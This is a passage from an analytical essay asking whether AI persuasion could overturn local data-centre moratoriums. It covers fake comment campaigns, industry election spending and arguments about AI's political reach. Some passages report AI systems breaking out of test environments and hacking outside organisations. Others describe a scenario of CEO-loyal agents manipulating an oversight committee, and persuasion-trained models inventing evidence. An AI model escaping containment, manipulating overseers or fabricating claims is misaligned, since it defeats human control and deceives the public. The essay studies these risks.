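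AI's main contribution may be to make every letter different, since identical letters are easy to discount. In a field experiment in 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to over 7,000 American state legislators, some written by people and the rest by GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's. Legislators replied to the AI-written emails only about two percentage points less often. That suggests most offices couldn't tell the difference or didn't mind, but legislators can reply to an email without changing how they vote.

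### Letters in support of data centres

Two disputes in 2026 involved letters that the named senders said they had never written. Published accounts of both describe form letters and do not mention AI.

In Coweta, Oklahoma, council members received nearly 300 almost identical emails in favour of a proposed data centre, apparently through a website that generates letters to officials. The vice mayor recognised the name on one email and contacted that resident, who hadn't written it and opposed the project. Another reportedly used the name of a council member's dead relative. TheBlaze's report relies heavily on a local activist who opposed the project, and nobody has established who sent the emails.

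The other case concerns Project Jupiter, a $165 billion data-centre development in New Mexico that is expected to serve Oracle and OpenAI. For *New Mexico residents say their names used without permission*, Bowling (2026) interviewed three people whom canvassers had approached at petrol stations and shops. All three recalled expressing doubts or opposition, then giving their email addresses to get more information. Soon afterwards, letters supporting the project's air-quality permit appeared in their names on a state website.

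The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, then examined all 17,419 comments on the permit. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*, reports that between 10,000 and 10,600 contained the same letter of support. Most of the roughly 9,000 internet addresses behind them sent only one comment each. About 4,700 other comments, mostly against the permit, came from 17 addresses. Another 22, in the names of public officials and organisations, came from one computer.

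Removing the supporting form letters and the comments from those 17 addresses would leave about 2,100 to 2,700 comments, or roughly 12% to 16% of the total. The excluded comments weren't necessarily fake, since a real supporter can send a form letter and an opposition group might submit its members' comments from one office. Torrez said his review didn't establish who was responsible for any particular comment, but that many couldn't be counted as a measure of public opinion until someone had verified them.

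### Would this work on a town council?

A small-town council can check whether its mail is genuine more easily than a state agency can. In Coweta, one message to one resident was enough to raise suspicion. AI could have made the 300 emails look different, but a resident could still have denied writing one.

Public hearings are even harder to fake, but a sponsor can use AI to write speeches for real people. Anthropic found that the campaign linked to the United Arab Emirates had ghost-written testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, under the name of a real Sudanese human rights organisation. A developer could do something similar, but it would need residents willing to speak for it, and their neighbours could ask who had written the speeches.

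Even genuine emails don't always sway officials. In Box Elder County, a newspaper reviewed public records and found only seven emails to the commissioners in favour of the data centre, about 2% of the total. The commissioners approved the project, and two who had backed it then lost their primaries by wide margins. Other councils may now worry more about the next election than about the emails they receive. Fake emails would be a poor guide to that election, because their supposed senders can't vote.

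Fake letters could still help a developer when a council member already wants to approve a project and needs an excuse, or when officials believe a silent majority supports it. They could also help with permits from state agencies, where staff may never meet the people who comment. Using AI honestly is less risky for the developer. It could help real supporters write detailed letters about jobs or tax revenue, and opponents could use the same tools to explain their concerns.

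### What exposure costs the sponsor

The developer in Coweta abandoned its project at the end of March 2026, after intense local opposition and scrutiny of the emails. The opposition alone might have been enough to end the project, but the emails gave residents another reason not to believe its promises. In New Mexico, Torrez is considering whether anyone broke criminal law and has asked the developers and their contractors to preserve their records.

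Those who pay for a campaign aren't always the ones penalised. After the net neutrality case, three marketing firms that had supplied fake comments agreed to pay $4.4 million. New York's attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies behind the campaign had known about the fraud, and they paid nothing. A developer that hires a consultant, who then hires a software firm, might also be able to plead ignorance, though residents might not accept that defence even if a court did.

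Much depends on when suspect comments are reported. Torrez wrote to New Mexico's environment department while the permit was still pending, so the department could set the comments aside or reopen the comment period. In Southern California, the board had already voted by the time the comments were reported.

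## Has the AI industry's own campaigning changed minds?

Opposition to data centres kept growing while AI companies and their allies spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and elections. That doesn't prove the spending failed, because most of it didn't go towards persuading voters to accept data centres. Super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited amounts on US elections) mostly avoided the subject, and by October 2026 nearly all the election advertising about data centres opposed them.

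### Advertisements and local campaigns

In late 2025 Meta ran advertisements saying that its data centres in Altoona, Iowa, and Los Lunas, New Mexico, had brought jobs that revived small towns. Clubic's *Meta veut vous convaincre que les datacenters sont... cool ?* puts the cost at $6.4 million, less than three cents per American adult.

Common Dreams' *Big Tech Ramps Up Propaganda Blitz As AI Data Centers Become Toxic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Politico, reports that Meta's advertisements aired in Washington and nine state capitals. This suggests Meta was trying to reach policymakers rather than residents of small towns. If so, opinion polls are a poor measure of the campaign's success, since they wouldn't show whether a legislator had decided to oppose a moratorium.

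Other campaigns did address residents. Jackson and Totoni describe a network of nonprofits, including Virginia Connects and Texas Connects, which the Data Center Coalition set up to promote the industry. Virginia Connects spent about $700,000 in its 2024 financial year on mailers, texts and other outreach. The coalition says the network educates communities about the benefits of data centres. A Pennsylvania activist who had seen the local group's advertisements doubted they would influence anyone, except perhaps politicians.

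Some of these efforts gave residents new reasons for distrust. A group called Elevate New Mexico promoted Project Jupiter with a mailer showing a young woman who turned out to be a stock-photo model. The group's postal address was in Virginia, and New Mexico's ethics commission has sued to make it register as a lobbyist.

### What the super PACs bought

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, whose main donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules to replace state AI laws. Public First supports stricter rules. Half of the $80 million raised by its main fund came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

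The totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, runs a separate campaign, though Andreessen's firm is a major donor to both Fairshake and Leading the Future.

| Network | Cause | Spending | Candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lighter AI rules | at least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
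| Public First | Stricter AI rules | more than $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Fairshake | Cryptocurrency | $166 million | – |

Meta has its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project. According to Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, one of its aims is to counter state regulation of AI.

Leading the Future was probably less influential than its 41 wins suggest, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, citing a WIRED investigation, says most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, which seems inconsistent with 41 wins unless Stan counted only contested races.

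Voters often couldn't have known that AI was at stake. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes one advertisement that quoted President Trump's praise for a Utah Republican and another that praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. A win with that kind of help doesn't show that voters accept the industry's views, let alone that they would accept a data centre.

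Candidates backed by the industry may not accept its views either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. Donalds later supported state AI regulations that Leading the Future's donors opposed, and a group supporting him paid for an advertisement promising to protect families from data centres that raise electricity bills.

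The industry's best-known success was in New York, where Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Bores lost, even though Public First had spent $15 million to support him. But in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety, said Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks began, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Public First's spending could also explain that rise.

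Industry money may be most useful in primaries, where fewer people vote and candidates are less well known. A Montana Republican lost his congressional primary by 30 points after a super PAC with funding from Brockman spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent. By late October the two AI networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to The Intercept's analysis of election filings, relayed in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

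### The side that advertised about data centres

Opponents of data centres did most of the advertising about them. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports that campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on general-election advertisements about data centres, almost all negative. Democrats spent $140 million of it and Republicans $28 million. AdImpact, the firm that tracked the spending, found no advertisement that made an overtly positive case for data centres.

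Political ads on Facebook and Instagram also became more critical of data centres over the year. Pew Research Center's *On Facebook and Instagram, Political Ads Are Increasingly Critical of Data Centers* (2026) used an AI model to classify 20,751 political ads that mentioned data centres.

| Month in 2026 | Supported data centres | Criticised data centres |
|---|---|---|
| January | 42% | 31% |
| October (to the 24th) | 3% | 57% |

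These are shares of advertisements, so they don't show how often people saw each side. But the figures weaken the idea that the public rejected a strong industry campaign. Candidates who might have defended data centres mostly kept quiet or joined the critics. Republican and Democratic candidates who mentioned data centres on Facebook and Instagram were about equally critical.

Republicans also used the issue against each other. KERA News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reports that six advertisements in Georgia attacked the state's lieutenant governor, Burt Jones, over data centres before he lost the Republican primary for governor. One of the groups behind the advertisements had been attacking him over alleged corruption since 2025, so data centres were not the only issue used against him.

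### The Ohio Senate race

Jon Husted, the Republican incumbent in Ohio, is the best-known case of a candidate who apparently lost because of data centres. He had championed them as the state's lieutenant governor. His Democratic opponent, the former senator Sherrod Brown, called him "the face of data centers". Brown's campaign paid for billboards directing drivers to a website about Husted's role in Ohio's data-centre boom.

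Democrats spent nearly $28 million on advertisements about data centres in Ohio, where their candidate, Brown, beat the Republican, Husted. Republicans spent nothing on such advertisements, although Husted introduced a bill to protect households from higher electricity rates and insisted that he had always held the companies accountable.

Truthout reports that a cryptocurrency super PAC spent $55 million against Sherrod Brown. This was not AI money, and it may have had little to do with data centres. The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* (2026) found that cryptocurrency and AI groups usually leave their donors' main concerns out of their advertisements. The crypto money was also only part of the spending by the candidates and outside groups, which KJZZ's *Democrat Sherrod Brown wins Ohio Senate race* (2026) puts at more than $422 million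 by mid-October.

The strongest evidence that data centres hurt Husted is a leaked memo from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators. It called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" and warned that politicians across the country would avoid them if he lost. NPR has not confirmed that the memo is genuine. Even if it is, the committee may have exaggerated to alarm technology companies into giving more help.

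Husted had other problems, including ties to a bribery scandal and donations from Les Wexner, who once employed the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to NDTV's *Sherrod Brown Flips Senate Seat In Ohio For Democrats, Ousts Republican*. Trump's tariffs and the war with Iran, which had pushed up fuel prices, also helped Brown with working-class voters. Most Ohio voters thought Husted was too supportive of Trump.

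Brown also needed only a small swing. *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (CBS News, 2026) reports that he lost by four points in 2024, when Trump won the state by more than ten. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes a national wave that carried Democrats to victory even in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. A wave that size could have elected Brown even if the data-centre issue had won him no votes.

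South Carolina doesn't settle the question, because data centres were an issue there too. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, ran advertisements that called Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline". A super PAC with close links to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham in the last weeks of the campaign, by Miller and colleagues' count, but she lost.

### Why the spending might have worked anyway

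Nobody knows what would have happened without the industry's campaigns. Local opposition rose by 12 points in four months in Annenberg's surveys, but it might have risen more if the industry had spent nothing. The elections had no control group, and the campaigns chose where to spend, often backing candidates who were already likely to win or were in serious trouble.

For *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), Newsweek rated members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans were "boosters" of the technology. But Republicans in general were much friendlier to data centres than Democrats, and it was a bad year for Republicans. To show that supporting AI lost the boosters votes, Newsweek would have to compare them with more sceptical Republicans in similar districts.

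Voters' own explanations are not much better evidence. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Some would have voted the same way regardless, and people can call many issues major. HR NEWS points out that pre-election polls did not show AI ranking high among the issues that decide votes.

An advertiser could get a better answer by choosing towns at random, advertising in half of them, and surveying residents in all of them before and after. A national swing in opinion would affect both groups of towns, so comparing them would still show the effect of the advertisements.

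### Did the industry use chatbots to persuade people?

Press accounts of the industry's campaigns describe television, mail, texts and social media, but don't mention chatbots arguing with voters. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Leading the Future's list of its methods, which includes texting but no chatbot. Some of the texts could have involved an AI agent without reporters noticing, but as far as the published record shows, the campaigns tested money and advertising rather than AI persuasion.

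IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found 220 campaign advertisements made at least partly with AI by 11 October. They cost $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 campaign. Republicans and their allies accounted for 88% of the spending. Unlike a chatbot, a video advertisement made with AI can't answer a resident's objections.

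### When both sides have a chatbot

Opponents of data centres can use the same models as developers. Ace Parsi, who favours limits on data centres, has already used a chatbot to text voters. Travis Ridout of the Wesleyan Media Project thinks AI could also help candidates with small budgets make videos they couldn't otherwise afford, according to UA.News' *US campaigns spent over $137 million on AI ads* (2026).

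Two equally persuasive chatbots don't necessarily cancel each other out. In the invented town of 10,000 voters, 6,000 favour the moratorium and 4,000 want to repeal it. Suppose each side's chatbot talks only to the other side's supporters and converts 48% of them, the rate in the British experiments.

| Moratorium supporters the developer reaches | Repeal supporters the opponents reach | Voters for the moratorium afterwards | Voters for repeal afterwards |
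|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5,904 | 4,096 |
| 100% | 100% | 5,040 | 4,960 |
| 30% | 10% | 5,328 | 4,672 |
| 50% | 10% | 4,752 | 5,248 |

If each side's chatbot reaches the same share of the other side's supporters, support for the moratorium falls slightly, because it has more supporters to lose. But the moratorium keeps its majority even if both chatbots talk to everyone on the other side. The developer wins only if it reaches far more people than its opponents do, and far more than the texting campaigns did.

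The table probably overstates how well the developer would do. Many more people strongly oppose a local data centre than strongly support one, so the moratorium's supporters should be harder to convert. If only 24% of them changed sides, the moratorium would also survive in the last row, by 5,472 votes to 4,528.

It also assumes that nobody talks to both chatbots. The large experiments on attitudes don't show what happens when a second persuader replies. The second chatbot might reverse the first one's effect, particularly if it can show that the first made a false claim about water or tax revenue. Or the resident might believe whichever spoke last, in which case both sides would try to have the final conversation before polling day.

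Money helps a campaign most where it can buy people's attention. At the prices Chen and colleagues paid, a chatbot conversation costs only a few dollars, so a residents' group could afford a few hundred. A developer can pay for many more invitations, offer people money to talk, and test dozens of chatbot instructions to find the best. Residents can reach people for free through neighbours, churches and public meetings, and their invitations are less likely to arouse suspicion. They can also point to electricity bills that have already gone up. In a small town these advantages could outweigh the developer's larger budget, though the experiments haven't measured them.

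The company that supplies the model has a different advantage, because it could reserve its most persuasive version for one side, ban the other side's campaign from using its models, or slant the assistant that residents use to check both sides' claims. It might also want the data centre built. Opponents could switch to a rival company or to an open model, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded it. Small open models did well in the British experiments after extra training, so opponents who switched might not lose much persuasiveness. The supplier's advantage would be greater if the newest closed models became much more persuasive than anything opponents could get elsewhere.

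### Better terms instead of better messages

A developer can answer many residents' objections by changing the project instead of arguing for it. A Republican operative told NPR that the most popular position the party had seen was to allow data centres as long as they pay for their own energy. Residents can check that promise by seeing whether their bills go up.

Companies have started to offer more. Amazon has pledged cleaner backup generators and more information about its water use. Stan (2026), in *Meta pledged $1bn to towns. Its proof was a 1968 tax*, reports that Meta promised $1 billion to towns with data centres. But the one example Meta gave in detail, $50,000 bonuses for teachers in Louisiana, was funded by a sales tax from 1968. An offer like that may not persuade people who already doubt the industry's promises. One Pennsylvania campaigner against an Amazon-backed project dismissed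 the companies' new approach as "propaganda".

Money seems to appeal more to officials than to residents. Jackson and Totoni describe local governments in Missouri and Indiana that are short of revenue, partly because of state limits on property taxes. Festus, Missouri, pressed ahead with a data centre despite public anger, and voters removed four council members who had supported it. In Washington, Indiana, officials asked residents whether they would rather cut the fire department or the police, according to a candidate for the state legislature. The council rejected the data centre anyway.

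Residents in these cases may not have believed the money would reach them, so the cases don't show that good terms fail. A guarantee enforceable in court, such as a cap on household electricity rates or a bond like the one Perry now requires, would be a stronger test than a pledge. It would also make a chatbot more useful by giving the developer something new to tell residents that they could verify.

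## Does political influence need skills that research ability does not supply?

Research ability would probably make an AI system better at arguing, testing messages and planning a campaign. By itself, it wouldn't get the system a meeting with a council member, the authority to make promises for a developer, or more time before a vote. Rich and well-connected owners could provide some of these, but they can't easily win trust in a town that already dislikes them.

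Research capability is an AI system's ability to do scientific and engineering work, including work on AI itself. Deployment skill is the ability to put a system to use among people and institutions, which means reaching them, earning their trust, getting the system adopted and adapting to their response. The strong claim about moratoriums depends on the assumption that research capability would soon bring deployment skill with it.

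Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, made a similar argument to Lawfare in August 2026, saying that a chief executive with an army of obedient superintelligences might be able to "puppet the United States government". He defines superintelligence as AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. Such a system would be good at politics by definition, so the dispute is about whether automating AI research would produce one, and how soon.

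### The case that research ability is enough

The argument rests on five premises:

1. An AI that can do research can study persuasion.
2. It can use what it learns to train better persuaders.
3. It can run experiments quickly and cheaply.
4. It can plan a long campaign and carry it out.
5. Its owners can supply money and an audience.

The first premise is the most likely to be true, because AI already does some of the work in persuasion experiments, such as extracting claims from conversations. Kokotajlo says AI systems write huge amounts of code at Anthropic and OpenAI, although neither company has fully automated its research.

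Some evidence supports the second premise too. Reward models made open models noticeably more persuasive but helped commercial ones much less. An automated researcher might find a better method, or the easy gains might already be gone.

Experiments on conversations are cheap. Suppose a researcher compares two arguments on a 100-point scale, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. The researcher needs about 1,100 people per argument for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. At the $2.39 per conversation that Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated for recruitment through Prolific, the test would cost about $5,200. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 9,800 people per argument and cost about $47,000, which is still very little for an AI company. But Sunbury has too few residents for the one-point test, however skilled the researchers are.

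The fourth premise has much less evidence behind it. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google released neither the code nor the logs, but they accept that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. However, an agent that writes software can run it to see whether it works, while a campaign may not learn that its plan was bad until it has lost.

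AI companies and large developers have money, and AI companies also reach a very large audience through their assistants. But opposition to data centres grew while the industry was spending heavily on politics, so money and an audience may not be enough without a convincing message.

The argument also depends on the premise that a system which learns to persuade paid volunteers will be able to handle a real council. Its supporters rarely state this premise, and most of the objections concern it.

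### Where would an AI practise politics?

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not quickly produce a system good at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An AI that improved itself inside a data centre would get better at tests without necessarily getting better at what the tests are meant to measure.

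Reed argues that AI systems get good at the tasks they can practise, and that for most tasks AI companies lack the records this requires. Programmers have left a vast public archive of code, which is the work itself, while the archive for politics is mostly descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on it to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games, and doubts that predicting every word of a political biography would teach a model to become president.

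Learning more from each example wouldn't solve this problem if the examples don't exist. Reed also doubts that simulations could replace real examples, because an AI can't tell whether it has improved at a task it doesn't yet understand. Some information doesn't exist until people react to something real. For example, nobody knows what a council will accept in return for a data centre until somebody makes an offer, and the council members may not know either.

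The small models that learned to invent evidence for an AI juror show the danger of training on simulated audiences. A model trained to persuade simulated residents might also learn to invent figures, do well in training, and then lose a real town's support the first time someone checked them.

In a footnote, Reed exempts coding and some marketing, communications and legal work from his argument, because AI companies do this work themselves and can learn from the results. Writing persuasive messages largely falls within that exception, and it takes place entirely in text, where Reed thinks language models are strongest. His argument is therefore compatible with AI beating champion debaters in a chat window, and it applies mainly to parts of politics that happen elsewhere.

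Reed's answer is weaker on the objection that an AI might leave the data centre knowing little about politics but able to learn extremely fast on the job. He replies that researchers couldn't perfect such a learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But a method doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, and people regularly learn to deal with councils after growing up with no experience of them. An AI that had learned to adapt across thousands of software projects and games might be able to use some of that ability when dealing with a council.

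A reader of Reed's essay raised the further objection that companies will start in industries where deployment is easy, collect data there and improve. This has arguably begun in politics, where firms that sell texting agents already have tens of thousands of conversations to learn from.

### How slowly real campaigns teach

Conversations produce feedback within minutes, but a campaign gets only one result per election. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* illustrates the difference with two AI systems. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player in history after about three hours of training. The development of Waymo's self-driving cars goes back 20 years, because each stage required careful trials on real roads.

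Narayanan, a computer scientist, makes a similar point in slides for a World Bank conference. He says AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to "learn by doing", so the pace of adoption limits the pace of innovation.

Local politics is closer to driving than to chess, and data are even scarcer than for driving. To compare two campaign strategies by their election results, a developer would have to try each in a different set of towns. Support for restrictions varied widely between towns in November 2026. If the standard deviation was 10 points, the developer would need about 350 towns in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in vote share. Redbud's tracker listed 45 measures, so even a developer that campaigned on all of them would need nearly eight elections with that many measures.

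Good research could shorten the wait. If polls taken beforehand reduced the unexplained variation to five points, the researcher would need about 90 towns, which would take two elections. Getting the answer from a single election would mean reducing it to about 3.6 points. A very capable AI might manage that, and it could also combine election results with surveys and conversations, but it would still have to wait for the election.

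### From invention to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that AI's influence will grow slowly. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually, so "normal" here does not mean unimportant.

They separate the invention of a method, such as the large language model, from the products people build with it. Individuals then have to learn to use those products, and organisations and laws have to change to make the most of them. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, can take decades. Kapoor told the Internet Archive that 40 years passed between the invention of the dynamo, an early electrical generator, and the first electrified factories. Owners had to develop new machines and then reorganise their factories around them.

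Their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, stresses that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Texting agents have run into the same problem.

Kapoor also describes how removing one obstacle exposes others. AI now writes his code, but a company whose engineers produce a hundred times more code still needs people to review it and find out what customers want. Similarly, once letters to a council take almost no effort to write, their influence is limited by council members' willingness to read and believe them.

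Reliability is another obstacle, particularly in fields such as aviation, where operators may demand that a system work 99.999% of the time. A campaign can tolerate more errors than an airline can, but its tolerance may still be limited. If a chatbot makes 25 factual claims in each of 300 conversations and 99% of them are accurate, residents will still hear about 75 false claims, and opponents need only one good example for a leaflet.

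Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that many limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. That conclusion fits a moratorium well, because a better design wouldn't give an AI a vote on the council.

But the argument from slow adoption has an important gap. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a later essay in their newsletter, grants that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before causing harm. Persuaders don't have to wait either. A developer can send a town AI-written letters or text its voters without the town adopting anything. Only the developer has to learn how to use the technology, and developers can move much faster than governments.

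### What those who expect rapid change reply

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. It also predicts that the resulting models will be so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will become "moot".

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. They still don't expect it to lead to superintelligence, because better design wouldn't remove the external obstacles to building and using powerful systems. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, are more scathing about predictions of superintelligence, comparing the imagined AI to an alchemist's solvent that dissolves human institutions and leaves only progress.

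The AI Futures Project's own story about a power-hungry chief executive supports both sides in part. In August 2027, AI already does most of the company's software research. Later that year Agent-4, an AI system loyal to the chief executive, talks members of a government oversight committee out of seizing more power for themselves. It can do this before AI has spread widely because the committee members already work with it. Its successor starts shaping public opinion only in late 2028, once it has spread through the economy and government. Even with the scenario's rapid research progress, mass political influence comes through adoption, which takes about a year rather than decades.

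*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that their account of slow institutions may be right, but argues that this slowness is evidence only about the institutions, not the technology. This doesn't help the strong claim about moratoriums, because a moratorium ends only when an institution acts. It may still be a good reply in a debate about how transformative AI will eventually be.

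### Two predictions that could settle part of the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that both predictions are already failing.

The reply's case on forecasting is reasonable. It cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public and were about 20% behind superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The institute's simplest projection is that the models will catch up by mid-2027. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI tool that produced a forecast of 7% on one question in five minutes for $8. A rival tool gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster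 gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody will know until 2040 whether any of them was right.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not pull clearly ahead of people, so AI catching up would not refute them. They argue that much of politics is unpredictable for everyone. Extra calculation gives a computer a decisive advantage in chess, but they think a trained team with simple tools can already forecast almost as accurately as the available information allows. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that people have mistaken their own limits for the limits of a problem before. Biologists had reached about 40% accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins before an AI system reached about 90%.

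Both arguments are plausible, and a council vote may be harder to forecast than either example suggests. Unlike a protein's shape, a council member's position may change in response to a prediction, for example if the member learns that a developer considers them persuadable. Kokotajlo's own record also suggests that politics is harder to predict than technology. In 2021 he forecast AI's development up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions eerily accurate but say he got the social effects mostly wrong, which he acknowledged.

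The experiments don't yet test what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted about persuasion, because participants gave up little or nothing. The two researchers had already discounted an earlier test in which people could donate a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* also cites suicides that people have linked to chatbots, one of them after weeks of conversation. These cases suggest that long, intimate exchanges can seriously harm vulnerable people, but they don't show that an AI could choose a particular person, such as a council member, and lead them to a particular decision.

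It also isn't clear that accepting a data centre goes against a resident's interests. A household that gets noise and higher bills would lose, while one that gets a guaranteed tax cut might gain. The prediction is therefore least informative about the deals that developers would find easiest to sell.

### Six parts of the job

Deployment skill covers several kinds of work, and AI has progressed further on some than on others. The table draws on experiments and campaigns from 2020 to 2026.

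| Part of the job | What AI has done | What would be harder |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the decision-maker | Scored voters by how they felt about a candidate | Working out which council member might switch, and whom that member listens to |
| Gaining access | Got replies from state legislators almost as often as human writers | Getting a private meeting or an introduction from a trusted friend |
| Testing messages | Picked replies that moved survey participants further | Predicting how one town will react |
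| Building coalitions | Persuaded individuals to sign petitions | Holding together groups that want different things |
| Timing | Reached voters shortly before an election | Judging when a council is ready to compromise |
| Surviving exposure | Varied its wording so that letters look less alike | Recovering once residents learn who sent them |

AI's biggest advantage is in testing messages. In the British experiments, a statistical model picked out especially persuasive conversations. People are often poor at such predictions, and the 12 experts Chen, Kalla and colleagues consulted disagreed widely about how much of an advertisement's effect would remain outside a survey.

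A town publishes the names of its council members, so the decision-makers are easy to identify. An AI system could also read years of minutes to see how each member voted. But the minutes leave out much of what influences a member, such as a promise to a neighbour or a brother-in-law who works in construction. Someone who has lived in the town for 30 years may know these things without doing any research.

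Coalitions depend on bargaining as well as persuasion. A building union might support a data centre in return for local hiring, while a farmers' group might want limits on water use. An AI might be very good at finding a deal that satisfies both. But it could make promises only if the developer had authorised it to, and both groups would want to know whether the developer would keep them. The persuasion experiments didn't test bargaining, because the AI had nothing to offer participants except arguments.

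Whether a sponsor survives exposure depends heavily on its reputation. An AI can draft an apology in seconds, but after the disputed emails in Coweta, a well-written apology might only have made residents more suspicious.

### Skill, access and time

Some of these obstacles are skills that AI lacks. Others are forms of access that people haven't given it, or delays that no skill can shorten. People on both sides of the debate often treat these obstacles as the same, although research would help much more with some than with others.

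Research is more likely to supply a missing skill than to remove any other kind of obstacle. If a model misreads a council's mood because it was trained on few examples, better training or more records may fix this.

Access depends on someone else's decision. A council member can refuse a meeting, a company can refuse to let an AI negotiate, and a phone company can filter out an AI's texts. A capable system might earn access by being useful, or gain it by hacking. Lawfare's interviewer noted that AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations. But hacking could get a system only a council member's emails, not the member's trust, and would destroy that trust if anyone found out.

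Owners can also grant an AI access in advance. For example, a developer could authorise it to offer a town up to $5 million without asking again. Access would be easiest if officials already relied on AI for advice. A council member who asks an assistant to summarise the arguments gives it a chance to influence them without a meeting. In the AI Futures Project's story, almost everyone with ambition has handed part of their decision-making to Agent-5 by late 2028.

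Legal requirements, fixed schedules and the need to see results can all cause delays. A council may have to give notice before a hearing. Residents can't check whether a data centre has kept their bills down until it has been running for a while. An AI could show them results from similar towns, but they would still have to wait to see their own bills.

### A council vote in six weeks

Kokotajlo recommends testing a plan by writing out in detail what would happen if someone carried it out, a method he calls scenario scrutiny. He says many plans fail this test. The method works just as well on the idea that AI could lift a moratorium.

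In an invented example, a town's seven-member council will vote in six weeks on extending its moratorium for another year. Five members favour the extension and two oppose it. The developer needs two members to switch, which would defeat the extension by 4 votes to 3. The table gives invented but plausible durations for the work, assuming each step has to wait for the one before.

| Step | People alone | With a fast AI | With an AI that works instantly |
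|---|---|---|---|
| Study the members' votes and statements | 2 weeks | 1 day | No time |
| Draft an offer on bills and water | 1 week | 1 day | No time |
| Get the company's board to approve it | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Meet the two likeliest members | 1 week | 1 week | 1 week |
| Give public notice of the revised terms | 1 week | 1 week | 1 week |
| Total | 7 weeks | 4 weeks and 2 days | 4 weeks |

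With AI, the developer gets its offer in before the vote, which it would otherwise miss by a week. But making the AI infinitely fast would save only two more days, because the remaining steps depend on other people and on the rules.

Even if the AI meets the deadline, it may lose the vote by picking the wrong two members. Each of them may have voted on data centres only once or twice, so the system would have to guess from their votes on other subjects, their public remarks and the behaviour of similar councils. Research ability would help most here, and a better model might guess well. For now, a long-serving local lobbyist might do better, having known both members for years.

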